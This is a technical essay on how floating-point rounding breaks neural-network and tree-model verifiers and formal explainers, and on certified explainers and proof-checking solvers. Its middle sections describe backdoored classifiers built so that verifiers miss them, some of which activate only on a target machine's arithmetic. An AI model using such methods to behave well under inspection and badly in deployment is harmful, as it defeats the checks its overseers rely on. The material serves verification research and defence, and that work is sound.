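Suppose a model adds 100,000,000, x and −100,000,000, and predicts class 1 if the total is above 0.5. For x = 1, the exact total is 1, whatever the order of addition. In 32-bit floating point, however, a program that adds from left to right gets 0 and predicts class 0, while a program that cancels the large numbers first gets 1 and predicts class 1. An explainer that uses exact arithmetic will report that x = 1 guarantees class 1, which is false for the first program.

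Trained networks rarely contain numbers like these, but a single neuron can add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor and the software library. The resulting differences are usually tiny and change a prediction only when two classes have almost the same score.

### Counterexamples to a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such near-ties. They trained one network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small photographs (CIFAR-10). They verified both with MIPVerify, which turns a network into a mixed-integer problem and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. MIPVerify is a complete verifier, so with enough time it should either prove a property or find a counterexample.

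Their search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify is about to stop reporting it as robust. They narrowed the brightness factor down to a gap of one ten-millionth.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change to that image that brings the network closest to a different prediction.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, for up to 1,000 rounds, until the running network changes its prediction.

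They applied this to 32 images from each dataset, using five ways the PyTorch library can compute a convolution, the main operation in an image network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample to a property MIPVerify had reported as proved.

| How PyTorch computes the convolution | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
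| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, produced the most counterexamples. The network and the proofs were the same in every row, so how often the search succeeded depended partly on a software setting that MIPVerify did not model.

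Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, a verifier that uses bounds and sometimes fails to reach a decision. It verified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened versions. Its loose bounds happened to work as a safety margin. But they also found counterexamples to CROWN's proofs on all five implementations, using a network built for the purpose.

Rounding is unlikely to cause a wrong answer by chance when someone explains an ordinary network. Suppose the smallest margin in a query is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and rounding can shift it by a millionth. Then one query in a million has a margin close enough to zero for rounding to change the answer. At one query per pixel, fewer than one in a thousand explanations of a 784-pixel digit image would be affected. This estimate assumes that nobody designed the network to go wrong.

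### Networks designed to mislead the verifier

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network around a sum like the one above. The running network adds the small number last and keeps it. MIPVerify's solver can add it earlier and lose it, and the verifier then misses half of the network's behaviour. The researchers tried 8,500 parameter settings with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. For every setting, all three reported that no counterexample existed, although one did.

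They then hid this construction in a digit classifier as a backdoor. A small mark on the image makes the network add one to the digit it would otherwise predict. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images had a counterexample, the same as for the network without the backdoor. The correct figure was 100%. Two ordinary adversarial attacks had success rates above 30% and 90%, but both missed the backdoor when its trigger was a more complex mark.

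Zombori and colleagues also ran quick tests on four other verifiers. ReluVal, which computes with intervals, found the counterexample in the simple network every time. On the backdoored classifier, Neurify wrongly reported all 1,000 images as safe, though infinite values among its bounds suggest that it also had an ordinary bug. nnenum wrongly reported 180 of 980 images as safe, and RefinePoly 33 of 980; both left the rest undecided. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly, a method designed to allow for rounding, with a mixed-integer solver that may have reintroduced the rounding problem.

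Zombori and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly changes every weight by up to a billionth of its size. The original classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%. In the backdoored one, the change stops two huge weights from cancelling exactly, which permanently disables the backdoor about half the time. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images. The defence is specific to this attack, and the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

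### When the machine is the trigger

A verifier with sound bounds on the exact network would have caught that backdoor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a later attack that such bounds do not stop. Szász and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to the environment the network runs in, such as its arithmetic precision or the order in which it adds numbers.

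The sum from the start of this section shows why this works. For x = 1, a verifier can prove that the exact total is 1, but a machine that adds from left to right gets 0. A malicious designer can use this total as a switch, so that the network behaves well on an inspector's machine and badly on a customer's. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because that only brings it closer to the exact model, and the customer's machine runs a different one.

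To rule out such a backdoor, a verifier needs either the exact order and precision of the operations on the target machine or bounds that cover every possible order. With the first option, the guarantee holds only for one implementation. The second requires a lot of computation because, as Zombori and colleagues point out, the number of ways to group a parallel sum grows exponentially with its length.

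Murray tested whether a very cautious method would avoid the problem. A Lipschitz-based certifier computes a number L that limits how fast the margin can fall as the input changes. It certifies an input if

margin > L × ε

where ε is the largest permitted change. L is usually an overestimate, so there should be room for some rounding. The certifier that Murray tested also computed with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it.

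For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only when ε was between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and none at the usual values. Murray then added a large constant to one layer of each network and cancelled it in the next. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false at the usual ε. For the CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. These counts are minimums because the search could have missed some. The proof behind the certifier was still valid, since it covers only networks that run in exact arithmetic.

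Few verifiers have closed the gap since the first of these studies. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV still assume real arithmetic for the network and their own calculations. α,β-CROWN is a successor of CROWN, and nnenum is one of the tools that Zombori and colleagues caused to give wrong results. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations by rounding its intervals safely. ERAN, the toolkit that includes DeepPoly, and the less widely used FMIPVerify and QNNVerifier also account for rounding in the network. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* likewise describes a significant gap between verifiers' theoretical soundness and their implementations in standard floating point.

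### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

Rounding also complicates judging at VNN-COMP, where the organisers use counterexamples to decide which tool is right. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the input region changes the problem, so two contradictory answers can both be correct.

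Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1, the margin is 1.00005 − x, and the tolerance is 0.0001. The smallest margin in the region is 0.00005, at x = 1, so a tool that answers "verified" is right. Another tool submits x = 1.0001 as a counterexample, and the margin there is −0.00005. That input lies outside the region but within the tolerance, so the counterexample is also accepted.

Since 2026, the submitted input has to satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running trained models, and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that answered "verified" gets a penalty. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the result doesn't count against other tools.

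The new rule rejects x = 1.0001 in the example. But the second tool could submit x = 1 instead, where the margin of 0.00005 is within the output tolerance, and both tools would again get full points. The organisers chose this compromise so that tools would not lose points for small differences between their arithmetic and the reference program's.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is a rounded calculation, which may differ from the exact network that most proofs describe. A counterexample very close to the boundary could be valid in one version of ONNX Runtime and invalid in another. Using a single version makes the competition's results reproducible but doesn't determine which version is right. Users of an explainer have an easier choice because they can test a counterexample on the machine that makes their predictions.

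### Tree models and their thresholds

Decision trees do little arithmetic, but rounding can affect them more abruptly, because a tiny difference in a number can send an input down a different branch to a very different prediction.

tidymodels, a collection of packages for the R language, documents an example. One of its packages translates trained tree models into R formulas or database queries. Some models, including those made with XGBoost, convert their data to 32 bits, while R and most databases use 64. In the example, a training value of 6.226 became a threshold of 6.2259998. The original model also converts a new input of 6.226 to 32 bits, finds it equal to the threshold, and applies the rule for values at or below it. The translated model compares 6.226 with 6.2259998 at 64 bits and applies the rule for values above it.

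A formal explainer that made the same mistake could issue a false guarantee. Suppose the model predicts class 1 above the threshold and class 0 otherwise. For an input of 7, the explainer reports that any value above 6.2259998 guarantees class 1. A user then tries 6.226, which is above 6.2259998, but the model predicts class 0.

The documented cases come from programs that convert models between formats, but formal explainers must also convert models to encode them. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* describes a decision tree deliberately built to fail, whose predictions changed by as much as 191 after conversion from scikit-learn to ONNX, a common file format for models. Keeping the number types consistent across both versions reduced the largest difference to 0.00002.

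*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* describes a related mismatch. scikit-learn converts each feature to 32 bits and compares it with a 64-bit threshold, but ONNX requires both to have the same type. If the converter rounds the threshold to the nearest 32-bit number, it may round up, and an input equal to the new threshold then takes the wrong branch. For tests of the form "x ≤ threshold", rounding down always preserves the result, because no 32-bit number lies between the rounded threshold and the original.

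shapiq, a library that computes Shapley-based explanations, stores two settings with each tree to keep track of such differences. One is whether the inputs have 32 or 64 bits, and the other is whether the test is "≤" or "<".

The one-in-a-million estimate for neural networks doesn't apply to trees. According to tidymodels, inputs are likely to fall exactly on a threshold when the data are rounded, as with ages in years or prices in cents, or when users score the same data they trained on. An explainer's developer can test for the problem by running the encoding and the original model on inputs at each threshold and just above and below it. Random inputs would probably miss these values.

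Forests and boosted trees also add up their trees' outputs, so the order of operations can affect their results too. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) presents VoTE, a verifier for these models, and notes that libraries calculate averages in different ways. VoTE adds the outputs and then divides by the number of trees, while other software may divide each output first. If ten trees each output 1, the first method gives exactly 1. The second adds 0.1 ten times, which gives 0.9999999999999999 in 64-bit arithmetic. A rule that approves a loan only when the average is at least 1 would therefore approve it under the first method but not the second. To avoid such mismatches, VoTE uses the same precision and formula as the libraries whose models it verifies.

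More accurate arithmetic can make the mismatch worse. *TreeWalker* (2026) presents a program that runs tree models and adds XGBoost's 32-bit outputs in 64-bit arithmetic. The program's totals were closer to the exact sum than XGBoost's on all 117,096 rows in the comparison. An explainer that did the same would follow the mathematical model more closely than XGBoost does, so it could be wrong about XGBoost's prediction in a near-tie.

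### What it costs to allow for rounding

A verifier can make its own bounds safe by outward rounding, that is, by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose it bounds the sum (100,000,000 + x) − 100,000,000 in 32-bit floating point, with x between 0 and 1. The first addition gives at most 100,000,001, which the verifier rounds up to 100,000,008. After the subtraction, its bounds on the total are 0 and 8. These bounds are correct for the exact model and for a program that adds in the same order at the same precision. But they are eight times wider than necessary, so the verifier can't prove the true claim that the total is below 2.

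A safety margin for rounding error must be calculated for the particular network. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, for example, guarantees nothing, because a network can have rounding errors of any size.

Murray developed such a calculation for Lipschitz-based certification. The new certifier computes a limit D on how far rounding can shift the margin anywhere in the permitted region, and certifies an input only if

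margin > L × ε + D

It rejected all of the false certificates from the earlier experiments. To measure how many certifications are lost by allowing for 32-bit rounding, Murray counted the correctly classified test images that the certifier could certify, first assuming exact arithmetic and then allowing for rounding. The table compares the results with those of GPUPoly, the version of DeepPoly for graphics cards.

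| Test set | Murray's method, exact | Murray's method, rounding | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 75.4% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

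GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every multiplication, and these build up from layer to layer, while Murray's method adds a single allowance at the output. The comparison is biased in GPUPoly's favor, because Murray counted only part of GPUPoly's rounding error and gave it a smaller region to verify. In its own 32-bit mode, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five test sets.

Murray's figures for rounding depend on measurements from running the network at 64 bits before deployment. Without those measurements, the result for photographs falls to 17.0%. For networks that run at 64 bits, allowing for rounding did not reduce what either tool could certify, but at 16 bits neither tool could certify any images. People who choose such low precision to save time or memory therefore lose these guarantees.

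The certifier also depends on assumptions about the machine. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq for standard rounding, but TensorFlow's 32-bit mode replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray extended the theory to cover this but did not check the extension in Rocq. The certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

Encoding each floating-point operation exactly avoids loose bounds, but few tools can handle the resulting verification problems. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general program verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code. No tool proved more than 76 properties. ESBMC, which gave no wrong answers in two of its three configurations, settled at most 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC settled up to 375 correctly, but in that configuration it also reported 69 nonexistent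 violations. Another tool, PeSCo, wrongly reported between 10 and 27 properties as proved, so encoding rounding exactly does not protect users from ordinary bugs in the verifier.

A model's developer can also remove the rounding instead of accounting for it. If all weights and neuron outputs are whole multiples of fixed step sizes, and the numbers stay small enough, every sum is exact and the order of addition doesn't change the result. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach for neural networks, but it requires a different kind of network. They noted in 2020 that researchers had done little work on training such networks to be robust.

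The change is much simpler for boosted trees. If a developer rounds every leaf value and the base score to a multiple of 1/1,024, 32-bit addition is exact in any order as long as no running total exceeds 16,384. Rounding may change predictions in near-ties, so the developer has to deploy the rounded model as well as explain it.

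## An explainer proved correct in a proof assistant

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tries, a proof about the explainer's code can cover every input. Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) produced such a proof in *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* for an explainer of monotonic classifiers, which are so simple that the explainer needs neither an encoding nor a solver. They used Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. People write definitions, programs and proofs in Coq, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Coq can also turn the proved algorithm into executable code.

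### Explaining a student's grade

A classifier is monotonic if raising one feature, with the others unchanged, never lowers the predicted class. The classes therefore need an order, such as grades from F up to A. If x ≤ y means that no feature of x is larger than the same feature of y, the condition is

x ≤ y → κ(x) ≤ κ(y)

The algorithm that Hurault and Marques-Silva proved correct comes from *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021), where the running example is a model that grades students. Its four features are marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R). The model computes

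score = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R)

and gives an A for a score of at least 9, a B from 7, a C from 5, a D from 4, an E from 2 and an F below that. It is monotonic because no weight is negative, and the larger of two numbers can't fall when one of them rises.

The student whose grade is being explained has the marks (10,10,5,0), which give a score of 9.5 and an A. The algorithm keeps two copies of these marks, a lower input and an upper input. To test whether it can free a feature, it sets that feature to its lowest value in the lower input and its highest value in the upper input, then runs the model on both. If both still get an A, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm restores the student's mark in both copies and keeps the feature in the explanation.

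| Feature tested | Lower input | Score and grade | Upper input | Score and grade | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0,10,5,0) | 6.5, C | (10,10,5,0) | 9.5, A | keep |
| Exam | (10,0,5,0) | 3.5, E | (10,10,5,0) | 9.5, A | keep |
| Homework | (10,10,0,0) | 9, A | (10,10,10,0) | 10, A | drop |
| Project | (10,10,0,0) | 9, A | (10,10,10,10) | 10, A | drop |

The output is {quiz, exam}, so full marks in those two guarantee an A whatever the student does in the homework and the project.

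This is the deletion algorithm with two runs of the model in place of each solver query. In the last row, every student with full marks in the quiz and exam lies between (10,10,0,0) and (10,10,10,10) in every feature, so the student's grade must lie between the grades of those two inputs, which are both A. If the two grades differ, as in the first row, at least one of the two inputs is a counterexample. The two runs therefore give the same answer as a correct solver, and a model with 100 features takes 200 runs.

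The algorithm finds a contrastive explanation by running the same procedure in reverse. It begins with every feature free, so the lower input is all zeros (an F) and the upper input is all tens (an A). It then fixes one feature at a time and undoes the step if the two grades become equal. Fixing the quiz leaves grades of E and A, so the quiz stays fixed. Fixing the exam as well would make both grades A, so the algorithm frees it again. The homework and project can both stay fixed, which leaves {exam} as the explanation, meaning that changing the exam mark alone can change the grade.

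Because the explainer runs the model itself, it can't get a tie-breaking rule or a base score wrong the way PyXAI did. Rounding is also less of a problem than for a verifier based on exact arithmetic. Rounding can make two numbers equal but never reverses their order, so a sum with non-negative weights remains monotonic in floating point as long as the computer adds the terms in the same order every time.

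### What the Coq proof adds

Roughly, the theorem is that for every monotonic classifier and every input, the program returns a sufficient set of features, and removing any feature from that set makes it insufficient.

The proofs of sufficiency and minimality are much like those for the deletion algorithm. Throughout the run, the model gives the lower, upper and original inputs the same class. At the end, every input that shares the kept values lies between the lower and upper inputs, so it gets that class too.

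The quiz is not redundant, because the later steps only lowered the lower input further, so setting the quiz to zero at the end still can't produce an A. Proving termination takes little extra work, because the algorithm goes through a finite list of features once, and Coq rejects any function it can't verify will terminate.

None of this is mathematically deep, and a careful reader could check it on paper. But the Coq proof is about the text of the program. If a programmer wrote code that restored the wrong feature after a failed test, a paper proof of the algorithm would still look right, but the programmer could not complete a Coq proof of the faulty code.

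The next step is to convert the program into a form that runs outside Coq. A Coq development contains both code and proofs. Extraction deletes the proofs, which don't affect the result, and translates the code into a conventional language such as OCaml. An ordinary compiler turns that into an executable, which the user connects to the trained model.

Extraction also removes the condition that the model is monotonic. In Coq, anyone applying the theorem to a particular model has to prove that condition. The extracted program doesn't require the proof. It accepts any model, and the list of features it returns looks equally trustworthy whether or not the model is monotonic.

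Hurault and Marques-Silva report that their experiments show that the approach is scalable. This fits how the algorithm works, because a proved implementation runs the model the same number of times as an ordinary one, and when the model is slow, those runs take up most of the time. Extracted code may handle lists and numbers less efficiently, but the algorithm does little of this work, with two model runs per feature.

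They also proved that the algorithms work for a larger family, which they call stable classifiers. Monotonicity can be relaxed because the proof of sufficiency needs only that when the lower and upper inputs get the same class, every input between them does too. For example, a thermostat model might predict class 2 (heat) at low temperatures, class 0 (off) at moderate ones and class 1 (cool) at high ones. It isn't monotonic, because the class number falls and then rises. But if two temperatures get the same class, so does every temperature between them, so comparing the two ends still gives the right answer.

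### Listing every explanation

A bank that wants to know whether an applicant's age ever matters to a refusal has to look at all the explanations, not just one. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations*, Contet, Defourné and Hurault (2025) extended the certified approach to compute them all, again for monotonic classifiers, and published their code.

The 2021 paper already contained an enumeration algorithm that uses a SAT solver to track which explanations remain to be found. The formula has one yes-or-no variable per feature, and each solution gives a set of features to fix. The explainer runs the model on the lower and upper inputs for that set. If the classes agree, the set is sufficient and the explainer shrinks it to an abductive explanation. If they differ, the explainer shrinks the set of free features to a contrastive explanation. It then adds a clause that stops the solver from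 returning any set that would lead to the same explanation.

For the student's A, a run might go like this:

1. The solver proposes fixing nothing. The grades are F and A, and the explainer finds the contrastive explanation {exam}. The new clause is "fix the exam".
2. The solver proposes fixing only the exam. The grades are C and A, and the explainer finds {quiz}. The new clause is "fix the quiz".
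3. The solver proposes fixing both. Both grades are A, and the explainer finds the abductive explanation {quiz, exam}. The new clause is "don't fix both".
4. The three clauses contradict one another, so the solver returns "unsat" and the list is complete.

The last step works because the two kinds of explanation overlap. An abductive explanation still missing from the list shares a feature with every contrastive explanation and contains no other abductive explanation, so it satisfies every clause and the solver could still propose it. A similar argument covers missing contrastive explanations.

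A solver bug has a different effect here than in the deletion algorithm. If the solver wrongly returned "unsat" after step 2, the user would never see {quiz, exam}, but the two explanations already listed would still be correct, because the explainer established them by running the model. Only the claim that the list is complete depends on the solver's answer. Proving that claim for a program that calls an outside SAT solver requires either assuming that the solver is right or checking its final "unsat" separately.

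Complete lists can also be too long to compute, and a proof that the program eventually finishes doesn't show that it will finish soon enough to be useful. For example, a model with 20 yes-or-no features might predict 1 when at least 10 of them are 1. If all 20 are 1, any 10 of them form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 abductive explanations alone.

### When the model is not monotonic

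The most demanding assumption is that the model is monotonic, meaning that a higher mark never leads to a lower grade. Suppose a trained model follows the grade formula except that it gives a B to anyone with a homework mark of 3, because of a quirk in its training data. The explainer tries the student's homework at 0 and at 10, gets an A both times, and drops the feature. It again reports that full marks in the quiz and exam guarantee an A, which is now false for a student with a 3 in homework. The program has correctly followed the algorithm that Hurault and Marques-Silva verified, but their theorem does not cover this model because it is not monotonic.

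Two inputs are enough to show that a model isn't monotonic, such as the homework marks of 2 and 3 here with everything else equal, but showing that a model is monotonic requires an argument about all pairs of inputs. Sometimes the model's form guarantees it, as the non-negative weights do in the grade formula. XGBoost can force a trained model to be monotonic in chosen features, but a user who relies on this option is trusting XGBoost's implementation instead of checking the model.

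Hurault leads ForML, a French research project that has taken up the problem. In a proposal for a doctoral project, *Abstract Interpretation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI4XAI)* (2024), the team called the monotonicity assumption "rather strong" and planned to prove it for each model by abstract interpretation, which runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values, much as a neural network verifier computes bounds. Talks listed on the project's page, *Formally Certified Reasoning in Machine Learning*, show that the team has since worked on verifying that classifiers, particularly decision trees, are stable.

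The explanation algorithm only needs to run the model, so it works even when the model's internals are secret. An analysis that proves monotonicity has to read those internals, which brings back the risk of misreading them. A bug in the analysis could make it accept a model that isn't monotonic, which could lead to a false guarantee.

### The code around the proof

The extracted program also relies on what other code passes to it. It needs the lowest and highest value of each feature, and a careless developer might take these from the training data. Suppose every student in the data scored at least 9 in the quiz. The explainer then tests a quiz mark of 9 instead of 0, gets a score of 9.2 and an A, and drops the quiz. It keeps the exam and the homework, and outputs {exam, homework}. But a student with those marks who doesn't hand in the quiz scores 6.5 and gets a C.

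A proof also can't show whether its definition is the one users want. The theorem is about sets of features, whereas PyXAI's developers at CRIL want sets of conditions. For the student with the A, "quiz and exam" is a correct answer by the theorem's definition, but it doesn't show that a 9 in the quiz would have been enough with the same homework mark.

The extraction program, the OCaml compiler and Coq's kernel also have to be correct. The extraction program that comes with Coq has not been proved correct, although Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau built and verified a replacement in *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (2024).

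This list is still short compared with the five layers of an ordinary formal explainer. Much of the improvement comes from the algorithm rather than the proof, because an unproved implementation would also need no encoding or solver. The unproved version would also be unusually easy to test. There are only 166 non-constant monotonic functions of four yes-or-no features, so a tester could explain all 16 inputs of each in 2,656 runs and check every answer by brute force. Any bug these tests missed would appear only with more features or more values per feature. The Coq proof rules out those bugs too, which is a real gain, but a smaller one than readers may expect from the word "certified".

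### What testers found in proved software

Testers have studied other proved programs more thoroughly than any explainer. The closest parallel is CompCert, a C compiler. Its developers proved in Coq that the machine code behaves as the source program requires, and they also produce the compiler's running code by extraction.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. It reports more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

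CompCert also produced wrong code at first, but the faults were in parts that the proof didn't yet cover, such as the code that reads the C source. Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's proved stages, even after about six years of processor time. They also found that CompCert could emit a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof relied on the developers' formal description of the processor, which left out that limit, so the theorem didn't rule the instruction out.

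John Regehr, who helped develop Csmith, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no bugs. By the 3/N rule, a million programs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 333,000 for programs of that kind. But the unproved compilers GCC and Clang also had no failures in the second run, so the result doesn't distinguish the proved compiler from the others. Any advantage from the proof would have to appear in programs unlike the random ones, or in new versions of the compiler, because a developer who adds a faulty optimisation can't complete the proof.

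Distributed systems, in which several computers have to stay consistent, depend far more on things outside the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers and some that gave users wrong results. Most were where proved code met unproved code, such as the code that reads files and network messages, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved.

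Both studies suggest that testers looking for bugs in a proved explainer should spend most of their time on feature ranges, column order, missing values and the connection to the model, and little on the loop that frees features.

Proof assistants also have bugs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues reported that developers had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. The worst of these let a user prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. One arose with data types that have more than 255 cases, because a fast evaluation routine confused some cases with others.

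Such a bug is alarming in principle, but it is unlikely to let through a false theorem about a 20-line algorithm. The people writing the proof would have to make a mistake in the program and then unknowingly use the faulty feature of Coq at the step where the proof should have failed. The risk is greater if someone has a reason to pass off a false proof as valid.

### Why forests and neural networks are harder

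In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva described certification as limited to monotonic classifiers and left other models to future research. There was more activity by 2026, but the main obstacle is still that most models have no shortcut like comparing two inputs.

The 2022 survey by Marques-Silva describes a method for single decision trees that checks every path to a class other than the predicted one and notes which of the input's values block it. In one example with five features, feature 3 blocks one path, feature 5 blocks another, and either feature 2 or feature 5 blocks the last. Fixing features 3 and 5 blocks all of them, and neither is redundant, so {3,5} is an abductive explanation. This algorithm is also short, so it is a plausible candidate for a proof in Coq. But it has to read the tree instead of only running it, so the proof would have to cover the translation from the file that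 scikit-learn or another library produced.

For random forests, a shortcut of this kind almost certainly doesn't exist. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* proves that finding one abductive explanation is complete for the class Dᴾ. A problem in this class combines the question "is there no solution?" with the question "is there a solution?", just as an abductive explanation combines sufficiency with minimality. An algorithm that was fast on every forest could also be used to solve every SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

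A certified forest explainer therefore needs a proved encoding, a proved loop and a solver whose answers it can rely on. Proving a fast modern solver correct is a far larger task than proving a loop over features. The developer rozlynd has started on the explainer in *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, a public code repository. The plan is to define the algorithm and prove it correct in Coq, then extract it to OCaml. So far the extracted program only computes a forest's predictions. It uses the processor's floating-point numbers, and Coq's developers state the rules for their arithmetic as axioms. Anything proved about the forest will therefore also depend on the hardware following those rules.

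Large neural networks are even further out of reach. The 2022 survey put the limit for unrestricted abductive explanations at a few tens of neurons, and Marques-Silva said in his 2026 talk that he had seen no improvement since the first experiments in 2019. Proving the explainer's code correct would not raise this limit, because the queries themselves take too long.

Another option is to choose models that are easy to explain. Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault (2026), in *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs*, search for models in which every prediction has an explanation of at most k features, for some small k. A simple case is a model that predicts 1 when at least two of three binary features are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two features with the same value as the prediction are enough to explain it, so k is 2. They search with a SAT solver, using an encoding they proved correct. In their experiments,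 the models were as accurate as random forests.

A false "unsat" is less dangerous in this search than in an explainer. It could make the user believe that no suitable model exists, but it couldn't produce a false explanation. If the solver returns a model, anyone can read its conditions and count the features in each.

For models that need a solver to explain them, ForML plans for explanation software that is either proved correct or outputs a certificate with each answer, so that nobody has to prove the solver correct.

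## Solvers and verifiers whose proofs a separate program checks

A solver with bugs can still be useful if it outputs a certificate with each answer. A second program, the proof checker, tests whether the certificate establishes the answer and rejects the certificate if it doesn't. The checker only has to follow steps the solver has already found, so it can be much smaller than the solver, and small enough to prove correct.

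An accepted certificate shows that the solver's answer for the user's formula is correct, even if the solver often fails on other formulas. Fuzzing bounds how often the solver fails on formulas the tester generates.

### Why "unsat" needs a derivation

The certificate for a "sat" answer is the solution itself, which anyone can check by substituting it into the formula. An "unsat" answer means that no possible assignment satisfies the formula, so its certificate has to be a proof.

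In the four-feature example, {3,4} is sufficient because no input with x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 gets the prediction 0. If p stands for the predicted class, the proof needs only two clauses of the encoding:

- not x₁ or not x₃ or p
- x₁ or not x₄ or p

The query sets x₃ and x₄ to 1 and p to 0. That reduces the first clause to "not x₁" and the second to "x₁", which contradict each other. A program can check this contradiction regardless of how the solver found it.

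Suppose the solver wrongly returns "unsat" when only x₄ is fixed, which would lead to the false explanation {4}. No certificate can support that answer, because the input (1,0,0,1) satisfies every constraint in the query, and valid steps from constraints with a solution never reach a contradiction.

Certificates for "unsat" can be far longer than the formula. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that if every "unsat" answer about a neural network had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

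SAT solvers nevertheless produce proofs of manageable size. As they search, they learn new clauses that follow from the formula, and in DRAT, the standard proof format, a solver does little more than print each clause it learns. The checker tests a clause by reverse unit propagation: it assumes the clause is false, fills in every variable whose value this forces, and looks for a contradiction. According to *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, Le Berre et al., 2025), writing such a proof can add less than 10% to the solving time, and the main track of the SAT competitions has required proofs for the past decade. Explainers that translate random forests into SAT can therefore use mature tools.

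### Proof logging with VeriPB and CakePB

The votes of a forest and the scores of boosted trees are sums, which are awkward to express as clauses. Pseudo-Boolean solvers work directly with inequalities between weighted sums of 0-1 variables. VeriPB is both a proof format for such inequalities and the program that checks proofs written in that format.

A clause is a simple inequality. "x₁ or not x₄ or p" becomes x₁ + (1 − x₄) + p ≥ 1, since at least one of the three terms has to be 1. The query about {3,4} then consists of five inequalities:

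1. (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₃) + p ≥ 1
2. x₁ + (1 − x₄) + p ≥ 1
3. x₃ ≥ 1
4. x₄ ≥ 1
5. 1 − p ≥ 1

Adding the first four and twice the fifth cancels every variable and leaves 5 ≥ 6, which is false. In VeriPB's notation, where each operation follows the numbers it applies to, the whole derivation is one line:

`pol 1 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 2 * +`

Addition and multiplication aren't always enough. Koops and colleagues give an example with five 0-1 variables:

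2x + 2y + 2z + u + v ≥ 5

2(1 − x) + 2(1 − y) + 2(1 − z) + u + v ≥ 5

Since u + v is at most 2, the first inequality requires at least two of x, y and z to be 1 and the second requires at least two to be 0, so the inequalities can't both hold. But if fractions were allowed, x = y = z = ½ and u = v = 1 would satisfy both, so a proof has to use the fact that the variables are whole numbers.

VeriPB has a division rule for this purpose. Because u and v are at most 1, the first inequality implies 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives x + y + z ≥ 1.5, and the rule rounds the right side up to 2. Doubling the result and adding it to the second inequality gives u + v ≥ 3, which is impossible. Neither inequality forces the value of any variable, so reverse unit propagation would not have found this contradiction, and the solver has to write out the steps.

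Other rules let a solver introduce new variables and record solutions. When the solver records a solution to an optimization problem, VeriPB adds the constraint that any further solution must be better. To prove that the last solution is optimal, the solver has to derive a contradiction from the resulting constraints.

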